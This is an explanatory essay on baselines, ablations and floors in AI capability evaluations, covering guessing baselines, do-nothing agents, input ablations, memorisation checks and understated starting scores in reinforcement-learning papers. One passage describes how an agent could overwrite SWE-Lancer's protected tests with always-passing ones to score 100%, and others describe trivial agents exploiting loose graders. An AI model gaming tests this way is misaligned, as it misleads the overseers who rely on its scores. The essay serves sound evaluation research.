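# Baselines and ablations in AI capability evaluations

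## What a score shows, and which comparison each claim needs

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. An evaluator chooses a set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or bugs in real software, runs the system on them and reports a score, usually the share of tasks it solved. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that decisions about funding, regulation and safety spending increasingly depend on these scores. But a score means little without another result to compare it with. Evaluators usually get that result in one of two ways. They measure a *baseline*, which is a reference result on the same test, for instance from a simpler program, an earlier system or a group of people. Or they run an *ablation*, in which they remove or replace one part of the system and measure how the score changes.

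Suppose an AI agent (a system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line) solves 58% of a set of 200 programming tasks. This invented result is typical in form, but the score alone doesn't show how hard the tasks are, how much the model contributed, or how the agent compares with a professional programmer. If the automatic checks are loose enough, a script that submits an empty answer every time might pass half of the tasks. If the software around the model retries each failed attempt until something passes, last year's model could reach 57% in the same software. A professional programmer given an afternoon might solve 95% of the tasks, or 30%.

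This problem predates AI agents. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineering students, Krishnamachari (2026) examines the claim that one way of ordering jobs in a queue cuts average completion time by 60% compared with another. That result could come from a real advantage, one lucky run, or an unrealistic choice of how fast jobs arrive. His revised version compares the two methods at four levels of load, with 30 seeds (a seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run). The reduction ranges from 63% at the lightest load to 92% at the heaviest, and it shrinks when very long jobs are rarer. With these details, a reader can see where the claim would fail.

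### What is under test

Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that we infer capability from a benchmark score, because anyone who treats the score as evidence of capability assumes some theory of what being capable means. People nevertheless tend to present scores as direct measurements. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) offers one theory of capability, taken from philosophy, in which a system has the capability to do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Competence means having the capability, while performance means showing it on a given occasion, and only performance is visible in a test.

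A model's score can differ from what the model can do, which is why evaluators care about *elicitation*, meaning the prompting, settings, tools and tuning they use to draw out its abilities. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak. Problems in the test environment can do the same. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent that could do a task may still fail it because it runs into a CAPTCHA or a rate limit. A system can also score well without having the ability that the test's name suggests, for example because test questions leaked into its training data.

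The system tested in an agent evaluation consists of a model and a harness. The *model* is the trained network that takes in text or images and produces output. The *harness*, also called a scaffold, is the software around it that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries. In the position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress that the two jointly produce every agent score, although scores are usually published under the model's name alone. They cite results on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness.

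Whether a test can tell models apart also depends on how much of the work the harness does. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) varies this share. When the harness carried out every critical step and the model only filled in templates, the models tied. When the model had to do everything, including writing out and submitting the final records, differences appeared. But for the weakest models, that setting mixed up wrong decisions after a fault with mistakes in the clerical work at the end. An intermediate setting, in which the harness did the clerical work and the model decided only whether to retry or skip after a fault, separated the two kinds of failure. So in the invented example, it matters a lot whether the model that scored 58% made the hard decisions or only filled in blanks.

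### The effect of one component

Say the agent has a search tool, and the evaluator wants to know how much of the 58% it accounts for. The calculation is a subtraction:

$$\text{effect}(C) = S(\text{system with } C) - S(\text{system without } C), \quad \text{all else equal}$$

Here $S$ is the score and $C$ is the component, the search tool. If the agent solves 49% of the tasks without the tool, the tool's attributed effect is 9 percentage points. The version without the tool is the *control*, a baseline that differs from the full system only in what the evaluator is testing. A programmer's score on the same tasks would be a baseline but not a control, because a programmer differs from the agent in nearly every way.

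Almost all of the difficulty is in keeping all else equal, because removing the search tool tends to change other things too. The agent may finish sooner and spend less money, so the comparison is partly between a large budget and a small one. Its instructions may still tell it to search first, so it wastes steps trying to call the missing tool. Its developers may have spent weeks tuning the prompt with the tool and no time tuning it without. Each of these is a *confound*, a second difference between the two conditions that could explain the gap in score. An evaluator can remove some confounds by holding the budget constant or rewriting the instructions, but each change requires a judgement about what counts as a fair test without the tool, and careful people could disagree about that.

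The 9-point gap could also be due to chance. If the evaluator treats the two runs of 200 tasks as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the gap extends from just below zero to almost 19 points. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so the evaluator can instead compare them task by task, which usually narrows the interval. Krishnamachari recommends this pairing wherever the design allows it.

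The SWE-bench Pro figures show how much the choice of control matters. The 9.5-point difference between the two harnesses is the effect of the whole swap and can't be credited to any one change, because the harnesses differ in how they execute code, which tools they offer and how they build the model's context. Zhang and colleagues also report a much cleaner comparison, in which adding a single search assistant to otherwise identical software raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points. Adding components can also have a negative effect. In a case they list from the software company Vercel, cutting an agent's tools from fifteen to two coincided with a rise in success from 80% to 100%.

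The word "ablation" comes from experiments on brains, where it means removing or destroying tissue to learn what that tissue does. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) traces this practice back more than two hundred years. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes the method as damaging a region in a controlled way and observing how the damage affects the ability to perform a specific task. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, brought the term into computing in a 1974 tutorial on programs that understand speech, which combined several modules, each with its own kind of knowledge. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), in its account of Newell's idea, explains that designers can know every part of a system and still not know how much each part contributes when they all work together.

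Newell added the condition that the system must still run, if less well, without the part. If deleting the code that reads the model's answers lowers the agent's score from 58 to zero, and deleting the model does too, subtraction gives each part an effect of 58 points, or 116 in all. The experiment has shown only that both parts are necessary. Researchers usually avoid this problem by replacing the part with a plain equivalent instead of deleting it, and there are formulas for parts whose effects depend on one another. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* notes that researchers often run ablations to justify a module they have already decided to keep.

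### Five kinds of claim

Which comparison an evaluator should run depends on what they want to say. Most claims about AI capability belong to one of five kinds.

| Claim | Comparison it needs | What could be true without it |
|---|---|---|
| "It can do X" | The floor: the score that guessing, doing nothing or answering without the question would reach | The test rewards something other than X |
| "It is better than Y" | Y on the same tasks, with the same resources and comparable effort at elicitation | Y had a worse harness, a smaller budget or less tuning |
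| "Component C is the reason" | The same system with C removed or replaced, all else equal | Another part, or extra spending, produced the gain |
| "It matches people" | A human baseline: the measured performance of a described group on the same test, under stated conditions | The people were novices, short of time or missing tools |
| "It helps people do X" | A control arm: comparable people who do the same task without the AI system | People would have managed just as well alone |

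Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. An agent that scores 58% might beat an older agent at 50% while a trivial script gets 60%. In that case "better than Y" is true, but "can do X" has no support. An agent might also score far above the trivial script and still far below any working professional.

The most common slide is probably from the second claim to the third. A new system usually combines several changes, such as a new model, prompt and search method, and the headline number compares the whole system with an earlier one. Krishnamachari writes that if most of the gain comes from a well-tuned ordinary component, the novel component contributes little, and the headline number doesn't reveal this. The second claim can also be weak if Y is poorly chosen. He advises comparing against the strongest reasonable alternative, because a win over a strawman "is worth almost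 nothing".

The last claim in the table is about people, and an agent's score when it works alone doesn't settle it. An agent that solves 58% of the tasks would add nothing for programmers who already solve those same tasks, while one that rarely finishes a task might still save them hours by finding the right file. Researchers call the difference that AI access makes *uplift*. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label because it suggests an improvement, which the evidence does not always show. Safety researchers generally use the word for a gain in capability that might create or increase a risk, while researchers on human performance use it for any measurable gain in output.

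### Does a solved problem need a baseline?

Some claims arguably need no comparison. If an AI system proves something that nobody had proved before, anyone can check the proof, and no control run would invalidate it. For example, on May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), a companion paper included comments on the result from nine leading mathematicians. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended a human-written version for publication in the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

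The objection is right that the event happened, and one verified case is enough to refute the claim that no AI system could do such a thing. Guessing isn't a plausible explanation, because random text doesn't form a valid proof.

But the word "unsolved" already implies a baseline. It means that nobody has solved the problem, which can be false even when the model's proof is correct. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Earlier posts by his colleagues had been more careful. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that one had praised the model for literature search and another had described the ten problems only as "listed as open". Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the list, objected at once. The Decoder reported his explanation that "open" on his site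 means he personally doesn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed.

Two months later it happened again, to people who were trying to be careful. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price announced that a language model had resolved Erdős Problem 333. As far as they knew, it was the first Erdős problem that a model had solved fully on its own and that no human had solved before. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. By January 4, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier solution. The two cases differ in the result of the literature search, which compares the model's solution with what people had already done.

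Verifying a solution also doesn't establish who or what produced it. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little headway if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to prompt it as though the problem were easier. Price would then pass each attempt to a fresh copy of the chatbot for criticism and repeat until the result looked workable, in effect doing a harness's job by hand. The finished proof can't show whether the model would have succeeded without him, but a run without his procedure could. Kapoor and colleagues faced the same question when they had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded after one avoidable human intervention, when it had lost track of where some credentials were. They recommend documenting every such intervention so that a headline does not overstate the agent's independence.

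A single success doesn't show how often a system succeeds. An agent with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in 300 attempts about 95% of the time, and a report of one success would read just like a report about a reliable agent. Some teams working on the Erdős problems have published how many they tried. Quanta Magazine describes a team led by Google DeepMind that ran the Gemini model over 700 conjectures marked as open, solved four and found old, forgotten solutions to nine more. A second DeepMind team reported in May 2026 that its agent had resolved 9 of 353, or about 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per problem. The second figure doesn't show progress over the first, because the 353 were only those problems that someone had already written out in formal logic. Still, both figures give a much better idea of what to expect from the next attempt than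 any single proof does.

Whether older methods would have been enough depends on the problem. The implicit human baseline is strong for the unit distance conjecture, because it was one of Erdős's best-known problems, mathematicians generally believed it was true, and it had stood for eighty years. An obscure problem on the list may have almost no human baseline, because perhaps nobody had spent a week on it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has identified 68 open Erdős problems as especially significant, and Bloom roughly estimates that AI had solved only three to five problems of that calibre by August 2026.

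Comparing how fast problems were solved before and after the new models arrived can't isolate the models' effect, because the site changed too. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved" between the beginning of 2024 and August 2025, some of them because somebody had rediscovered an old proof. That August, Bloom added a comment function to the site, and a community formed in which strangers, including the mathematician Terence Tao, corrected each other's arguments. Wouter van Doorn, one of the most active members, made progress on Problem 1102 that autumn without any AI. A faster pace after August 2025 could therefore come from the models, the comment section or both.

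## Finding the floor: guessing, doing nothing and answering without the question

On most tests, a system can score points in several ways without any ability to do the task, X. The highest-scoring of these sets the floor, because it could account for the largest part of a real system's score. A claim that a system "can do X" therefore depends on how far its score exceeds that floor.

### Chance

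Someone who picks at random among $m$ options is right $1/m$ of the time on average. If the number of options varies, chance is the average of $1/m$ over all the questions. Evaluators often rescale accuracy so that chance becomes zero and a perfect score stays at one:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

Corrected for guessing, a score of 40% on four-option questions becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20. The same score becomes 0.33 with ten options and −0.20 with two, where random guessing would average 50%.

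A rescaled score of 0.20 means that the system can reliably answer a fifth of the questions, if it guesses blindly at all the others. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a benchmark of intuitions about training neural networks, tests this assumption by rebuilding its questions with two, three, five and ten options. If a model can reliably answer a share $a$ of the questions and guesses at the rest, its accuracy with $m$ options should be $a + (1-a)/m$, and solving for $a$ gives the rescaled score. This curve fitted all four models well ($R^2$ of at least 0.94), although the fit looks slightly better than it should because it includes a one-option "question" that nobody can get wrong.

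The assumption fails when a model has partial knowledge. On four-option questions, a model that can always rule out two of the three wrong options and guesses between the remaining two scores 50% on average. Its rescaled score is 0.33, even though it can't narrow any question down to one answer.

Models don't guess evenly among the options. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) reports that two small models scored 21.9% on four-option medical questions after the researchers removed the images, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers attribute this to the models defaulting to one answer position. A system that always gives the same answer will be right as often as that answer is correct, so if 80% of the answers on a yes/no test are "yes", always answering "yes" scores 80%, and that is the floor. The score from always giving the most common answer is called the *majority baseline*,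 and evaluators should report it whenever the answers are unbalanced.

Another option is to remove the choices. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares chatbots on the same news questions with and without listed options. Multiple choice raised the average score by 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and by 21 points for GPT-4o mini, even though the researchers took the best of three graders' scores for the open-ended answers. Weaker models gained more, as expected if they guess more often. But guessing may not explain the whole gap, since a listed option can also help a model recall the answer, and a grader can reject a correct open-ended answer because of its wording.

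### The best of several guessers

Chance accuracy is too low a baseline when someone tries several prompts or several models and reports the best result. Ten people flipping coins on a 100-question true-or-false test will average about 50%, but the luckiest will usually score higher. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, therefore propose comparing the best of $k$ prompts with the best of $k$ random guessers.

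Let $F(j)$ be the probability that one guesser gets $j$ or fewer of the $n$ questions right, which comes from the binomial distribution. The probability that all $k$ guessers get $j$ or fewer right is $F(j)^k$, so the probability that at least one of them gets more than $j$ is $1 - F(j)^k$. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of correct answers for the best guesser, and dividing by $n$ turns it into a score:

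$$\text{expected best of } k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\left(1 - F(j)^k\right)$$

With three guessers and four true-or-false questions, the values of $F$ for 0, 1, 2 and 3 correct answers are 1/16, 5/16, 11/16 and 15/16. Cubing each value and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.9998, 0.9695, 0.6750 and 0.1760. These add up to the expected best score, 2.82 correct answers out of 4, or 70.5%. At least one of the three guessers has an 18% chance of getting everything right.

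The effect is still sizeable on benchmarks of realistic size. Yauney and Mimno calculate that the best of 10 guessers on 100 two-option questions should score 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers to reach that figure. So the correction matters most for small tests and long searches.

"Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning" tested how often a conclusion changes when the best of many prompts is compared with the best of as many random guessers instead of with plain chance. It gave six language models 16 tasks from a benchmark called BIG-bench Lite, with one, two or four worked examples in the prompt. Each experiment tried up to 200 different choices of examples and kept the best result. The best prompt beat plain chance in 255 of the 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it didn't beat the best random guesser. Most of these reversals came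 from a few tasks, such as spotting formal fallacies and identifying languages.

These were small models, which the researchers had compressed further to make the setting hard. When Yauney and Mimno applied the same check to other people's published results, it overturned between 3% and 10% of the above-chance findings. The correction makes little difference for a model that scores 90%, but a lot for a claim that a model performs "above chance" on a difficult new task, which people often make about dangerous or emerging capabilities.

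The formula assumes the guessers are independent, but two prompts to the same model tend to produce similar answers. The best of 200 similar guessers tends to score lower than the best of 200 independent ones, so the formula may set the bar somewhat too high. An evaluator can keep prompt selection from inflating the score by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it once on another. Sampling error can still move the score in either direction.

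A reader can apply the correction only if the paper reports $k$. Yauney and Mimno randomly sampled 20 papers on this kind of prompting from a 2023 conference. Three stated that they reported results for the best of several prompts, and one of the three gave the number of times it had used the evaluation questions.

### Agents that do nothing

Agents don't choose from a fixed list of answers, so evaluators can't calculate a chance score and have to run a trivial agent instead. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, did this for τ-bench, which tests whether an agent can handle customers' requests while following company rules. An agent that returned immediately without doing anything passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35%.

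The flaw is in how the benchmark scores requests that the agent should refuse. For example, a customer wants to cancel a flight, and the agent should look up the ticket, see that it is non-refundable and say no. The automatic check compares the final state of the database with the correct state, and for some tasks it also looks for certain text in the agent's replies. In this example, the database should stay unchanged and no particular text is required, so an agent that does nothing passes.

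Running the agent several times and counting only the tasks it passes every time is meant to catch unreliable agents, but an agent that does nothing behaves the same way on every run, so it still gets 38%. A second trivial agent, which dumped the whole database into its reply, scored 40% and 9.6%, because the text check accepted any reply that contained the right string. Zhu and colleagues found a related problem in WebArena, a test of web browsing. Some of its questions have no answer, and the language model that graded the replies accepted empty ones as correct, so a do-nothing agent passed 4.4% of the tasks.

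Plugging 38% into the rescaling formula would be a mistake. The GPT-4o agent would score −0.05, apparently worse than doing nothing. But correct random guesses are spread across all the questions, while a do-nothing agent passes only the impossible tasks. The GPT-4o agent may have solved half of the achievable tasks and then failed many of the impossible ones by giving customers refunds they weren't owed. A single combined score can't show this, but reporting the two groups separately would. So would changing the check so that a refusal counts only if the agent looked up the ticket.

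An agent can sometimes get a high score by exploiting flaws in a benchmark's setup instead of doing the tasks. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach. Overwriting files in the archive didn't require the password, so an agent could replace every test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. This shows how high a cheating agent could score, but it isn't evidence that any agent on the leaderboard cheated. An evaluator would have to read the agents' logs to find out.

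Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and found that nine reported no results for a trivial agent. The exception was GAIA, a test for general assistants, which they credited for reporting a search engine's score. The omission is hard to excuse, since a do-nothing agent takes minutes to write and costs almost nothing to run.

### Withholding part of the question

A capable model can do much better than guessing or doing nothing by picking up clues in whatever part of the question it sees. Evaluators measure how much better with an *input ablation*. They leave the system intact but withhold something it should need, such as the image, and check how far the score falls.

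The best-known early examples are from 2018, when several research groups studied tests of language inference. In these tests, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or neither. The researchers trained classifiers on the second sentence alone, and these still scored well above the majority baseline. The people who wrote the test items had left clues in the wording, often using words such as "nobody" when they needed a contradiction.

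Language models can also answer some multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models only the answer options from three datasets. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 model-dataset combinations, by as much as 33 percentage points.

When a question has several parts, the evaluator can withhold them in different combinations. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes four settings for medical exam questions with images: the options alone, the options with the question text, the options with the image, and all three together. The options-only setting shows whether the choices give away the answer, and the next two show what the text and the image each add. If a model refuses to answer because the image is missing, the floor will look lower than it is. *Are Multimodal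 Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) therefore uses prompts that state what is missing and require the model to choose an option anyway.

Recent results on medical images vary widely. The table combines figures from *LiteMedCoT-VL* and *PathoJev* (2026). *PathoJev* tests two models, with about 9 and 27 billion parameters, on questions about tissue samples.

| Source | Test | Model | With image | Without image |
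|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PathoJev* | PathVQA | 27B | 95.1% | 86.2% |
| *PathoJev* | PathVQA | 9B | 94.6% | 62.1% |
| *PathoJev* | WSI-VQA | 9B | 65.4% | 58.7% |
| *PathoJev* | MedXpertQA (90 questions) | 9B | 25.6% | 28.9% |
| *LiteMedCoT-VL* | Four-option medical questions | Qwen3-VL-4B | 53.9% | 36.5% |
| *LiteMedCoT-VL* | Four-option medical questions | Qwen3-VL-2B | 48.7% | 32.9% |

On PathVQA, the two pathology models score equally well with the image. Without it, the larger one loses 9 points and the smaller one more than 32. So the floor depends on the model as well as the test. A model that is better at using the text will find more clues in it, and a floor measured with last year's model may be too low for this year's. On MedXpertQA, the model does slightly better without the image, but the difference is about three questions and probably shows only that the image wasn't helping.

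A separate text-only model can also serve as the control. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) gives questions about chest X-rays to a medical language model that can't process images. The model scored 55.3% and beat two of the systems that used the X-rays, one of them by 10 points. It also answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about whether some finding was present, so much of its success on those questions may come from a bias toward "yes" rather than from medical reasoning. A second, weaker text-only model scored below every system that used the images, so all of them would have cleared the floor if it had been the only control.

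A low floor is achievable, at least for some kinds of question. Text-only scores on *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a test using CT and MRI scans, are close to chance. The researchers also split the results by correct answer. Without the image, the medical model MedGemma-4B almost always chose "no pathology seen", which made it very accurate on healthy patients and nearly useless on sick ones. Splitting results this way is an easy way to spot a default answer that an average would hide.

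Software tasks can be tested without the code, much as image questions can be tested without the image. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, and an agent normally reads the project's code to find the fault. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only the project's name and the text of the bug report, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted only if it exactly matched a file changed in the real fix. The projects average more than 700 Python files, so a random guess would almost never be right. The models scored between 60% and 76%, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest.

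### Inference, background knowledge or memory

A high score without the input doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong. Bug reports often say where the bug is. *Agentless* (2024) manually checked SWE-bench Lite, a different subset of the same benchmark, and found that around half of the bug reports named the location of the file. Even when a report gives no path, an error message may mention a class that a programmer who knows the project could trace to its file. Balepur and colleagues found that models can sometimes infer the missing question from the answer options, which takes reasoning. They found no evidence that memorisation alone explained the scores.

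I think this reply is right as a defence of the models and mostly beside the point as a defence of the tests.

A correct answer that a model reached from the patient's age doesn't support the claim that it can read X-rays, however sensible the reasoning. If the claim is that an agent can fix bugs in a well-known project, knowing the project's layout is a real advantage that will also help with the next bug. A memorised answer supports neither claim, because it won't help with the next patient or bug.

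Even if a shortcut works, a model may not use it when it has the whole question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 commonsense questions to detect reliance on the options alone. They tested 12 models and found no sign of it when the models had both question and options. So a high floor removes support for a claim without refuting it, and determining whether the claim is true requires a test on which the shortcut fails.

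Such a test can keep the visible part the same and change the part that should matter. *PathoJev* uses the same statement for two tissue samples, one where it is true and one where it is false, so the text can't reveal the answer. Both pathology models ranked the true case above the false one about 73% of the time, compared with 51% for a text-only control and 50% for chance. The 27B model was evidently using the images here, though it barely needed them on PathVQA. For multiple-choice text, *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes a control that pairs each question with the options from a different question. A model should then score at chance unless it is picking up clues in the options.

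Memorisation needs a different check, because a model can give a memorised answer in both the full test and the ablated one. Liang and colleagues compared old bug reports with newer ones and with reports from other popular projects. They removed reports that mentioned file paths or import statements, the most obvious legitimate clues to the right file. Of the remaining reports, o3 named the right file for 70% of those in SWE-bench Verified, 50% of the mostly newer ones from the same projects, and 47% of those from other projects. General skill at reading bug reports should have carried over better than that. The large drop within the same projects suggests that the models had seen these particular bugs before, but a project's files also move over time, so the models' knowledge of where things are may have been out of date.

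They also gave models the lines of code just before each fix, with no bug report, and asked them to continue the code. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage word for word in 31.6% of the tasks. This result is harder to explain by inference, although some fixes are so short that there may be only one natural way to write them.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguise the code instead. They reword the bug report, rename files and functions, reorder definitions and rewrite the code near the bug, while checking that the program behaves as before and the bug is still there. A class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. An agent that understands the code should still be able to fix the bug, but one that relies on remembering where QuerySet is defined can no longer use that memory. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise cut the success rates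 of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming had the largest effect.

That drop alone could mean that the disguise makes the tasks harder, so Chen and colleagues also applied it to bug reports newer than the models. Success rates held steady on those, although the agents took more steps. This is good evidence that familiarity had been raising the scores on the older tasks, but weaker evidence that the models had memorised particular fixes, because renaming also removes legitimate knowledge of how a famous project is organised. If the newer reports come from more obscure projects, the models would have had less of that knowledge to lose. Disguising old and new reports from the same projects would separate the effect of memorised fixes from that of project knowledge.

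A more direct test is to alter the problem so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) subtly changes the conditions of familiar puzzles in Chinese, and the performance of leading models of the time fell by more than half in some cases. But a model that gives the old answer may have treated the change as a typo and answered the original puzzle. Evaluators should therefore also run a version that points out the change. If the model then answers correctly, it could do the reasoning but had misread the question. *Recitation over Reasoning* reports that adding such instructions did not fix the problem.

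## Re-running the starting model before claiming an improvement

A paper on a new training method usually compares two scores, one from before the training and one from after. The starting model is the baseline, and the claimed improvement is the difference between the two scores. If the "before" score is 10 points too low and the "after" score is correct, the claimed improvement is 10 points too large. Researchers have little incentive to look for this mistake, because fixing it reduces the improvement they can report.

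The best-documented cases come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a maths problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely. After a few hundred rounds on different problems, the model usually scores much higher. This can look like evidence that the model has learned to reason better, since it was never shown a worked solution.

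### How the "before" score comes out too low

RLVR experiments often start from a *base model*, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Such a model may solve a problem and still get no credit. If the marking program reads only answers inside a box command, a correct solution that ends with "so the distance is 3√13" scores zero. The model may also continue past its answer and make up a new problem, and a crude parser then picks up the wrong number. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt often helps with both problems, because a base model imitates their layout.

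The settings for generating text matter too. *Temperature* controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word). In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models on three maths tests at temperatures from 0 to 1, and found that changing the temperature alone could move a score by up to 15 percentage points. They recommend tuning temperature separately for each model, because a value that suits the trained model may not suit the starting one. A tight limit on answer length also lowers scores, since a model that reasons at length may never reach its conclusion.

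RLVR repairs some of these faults as a side effect. An answer that the program can't read earns no reward, so the model soon stops writing answers like that. Suppose the starting model solves 64% of the problems but writes one in five of its correct answers in an unreadable form, so it scores 51%. Training that taught it only the right format would raise its score by 13 points, and one extra line in the prompt might have done the same without any training.

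### Seven popular papers

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting models' scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models with scores published by either Hochlehnert and colleagues or the models' makers. Most of the models belonged to Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Most of the papers had understated the starting score, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when others ran the starting model properly.

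Two of the seven papers show the size of the problem on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. One trained a model on a single example. Its scores come from a summary of the critique by Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?* The other, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), deliberately trained models on bad rewards. The standardised scores come from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

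| What the training rewarded | Starting model | Reported before | Standardised before | Reported after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to one example | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0% | 51.7% | 73.6% |
| Correct answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.3% | 78.5% |
| Random answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.3% | 70.8% |
| Any answer in a box | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.3% | 63.2% |

Measured from the starting model's standardised score, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from rewarding boxed answers disappears. The one-example method keeps about 22 points of its 38-point gain.

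But these subtractions compare scores from different setups. The "after" scores come from the papers' own setups, and a better one might raise the trained models' scores too. If it added 15 points to both models, the original gain would not change. Checking this requires running both models in the same setup, which requires the trained weights. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release those weights and the model's individual answers. They also concede that some of their comparisons aren't quite fair, because Qwen's official scores used worked examples in the prompt and the trained models had none. They argue that a method which improves reasoning should at least beat a prompt change that needs no training. That seems right, but the critique shows only that the papers gave too little evidence for their gains, not that the gains were false.

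Evaluation faults differ from paper to paper. According to Baobao Algorithm Notes, in one paper on training a model by rewarding its confidence in its own answers, the starting model was tested on school maths problems with an output format it couldn't follow. With the usual boxed format, the starting model beat the trained one. Another paper used a temperature of 0, which the documentation for the Qwen3 models warns against.

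The "correct" starting score is uncertain. In June 2025, when the paper on bad rewards appeared, the Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reported that putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the untrained 7B model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. The placeholder text beat every established prompt the team tried, including the one from Hochlehnert and colleagues. Added to 49.4%, this gain gives about 69%, within 2 points of the model the team had trained on random rewards. No one would have thought of that prompt in advance, so it's hard to blame a paper for not using it. A reasonable standard is to search equally hard for good prompts and settings for the starting and trained models.

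### Why random rewards can raise a score

Shao and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though random rewards contain no information about mathematics and should leave the score unchanged on average. Rewarding incorrect answers worked better than random rewards, raising the score by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. Random and incorrect rewards mostly failed on models from other families. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved clearly only when the rewards were correct.

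Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards mainly to a habit that the Qwen maths models already had. Before training, the 7B model answered 65% of the problems by writing Python code, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it reasoned in ordinary language. After training on random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90% of its answers. Shao and colleagues then induced the habit without training, by forcing each answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." The score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut the score of Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so it is not generally useful.

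A random reward probably strengthens one habit over another because of a limit in GRPO, the training algorithm that most of these papers used. GRPO limits how far one round of training can change the probability of a token, for example to between 80% and 120% of its previous value. If the model already chooses a token 90% of the time, its probability can never reach the upper limit of 108%, so the limit never stops random rewards from raising it. They can lower it only to 72% before the limit applies. A rare token can reach both limits. Over many random rewards, likely tokens therefore tend to become likelier. When Shao and colleagues switched the limit off, the steady gain disappeared, and the score rose or fell by chance from one seed to another.

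Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO on a toy problem with two equally good options, and it drifted towards whichever option it had favoured at the start. They also trained a Qwen maths model with random rewards. Two algorithms without this bias kept the model's score flat, as theory predicts, while GRPO raised it on one seed and lowered it on another. A single GRPO run with random rewards may therefore look like a success or a failure, depending on the seed.

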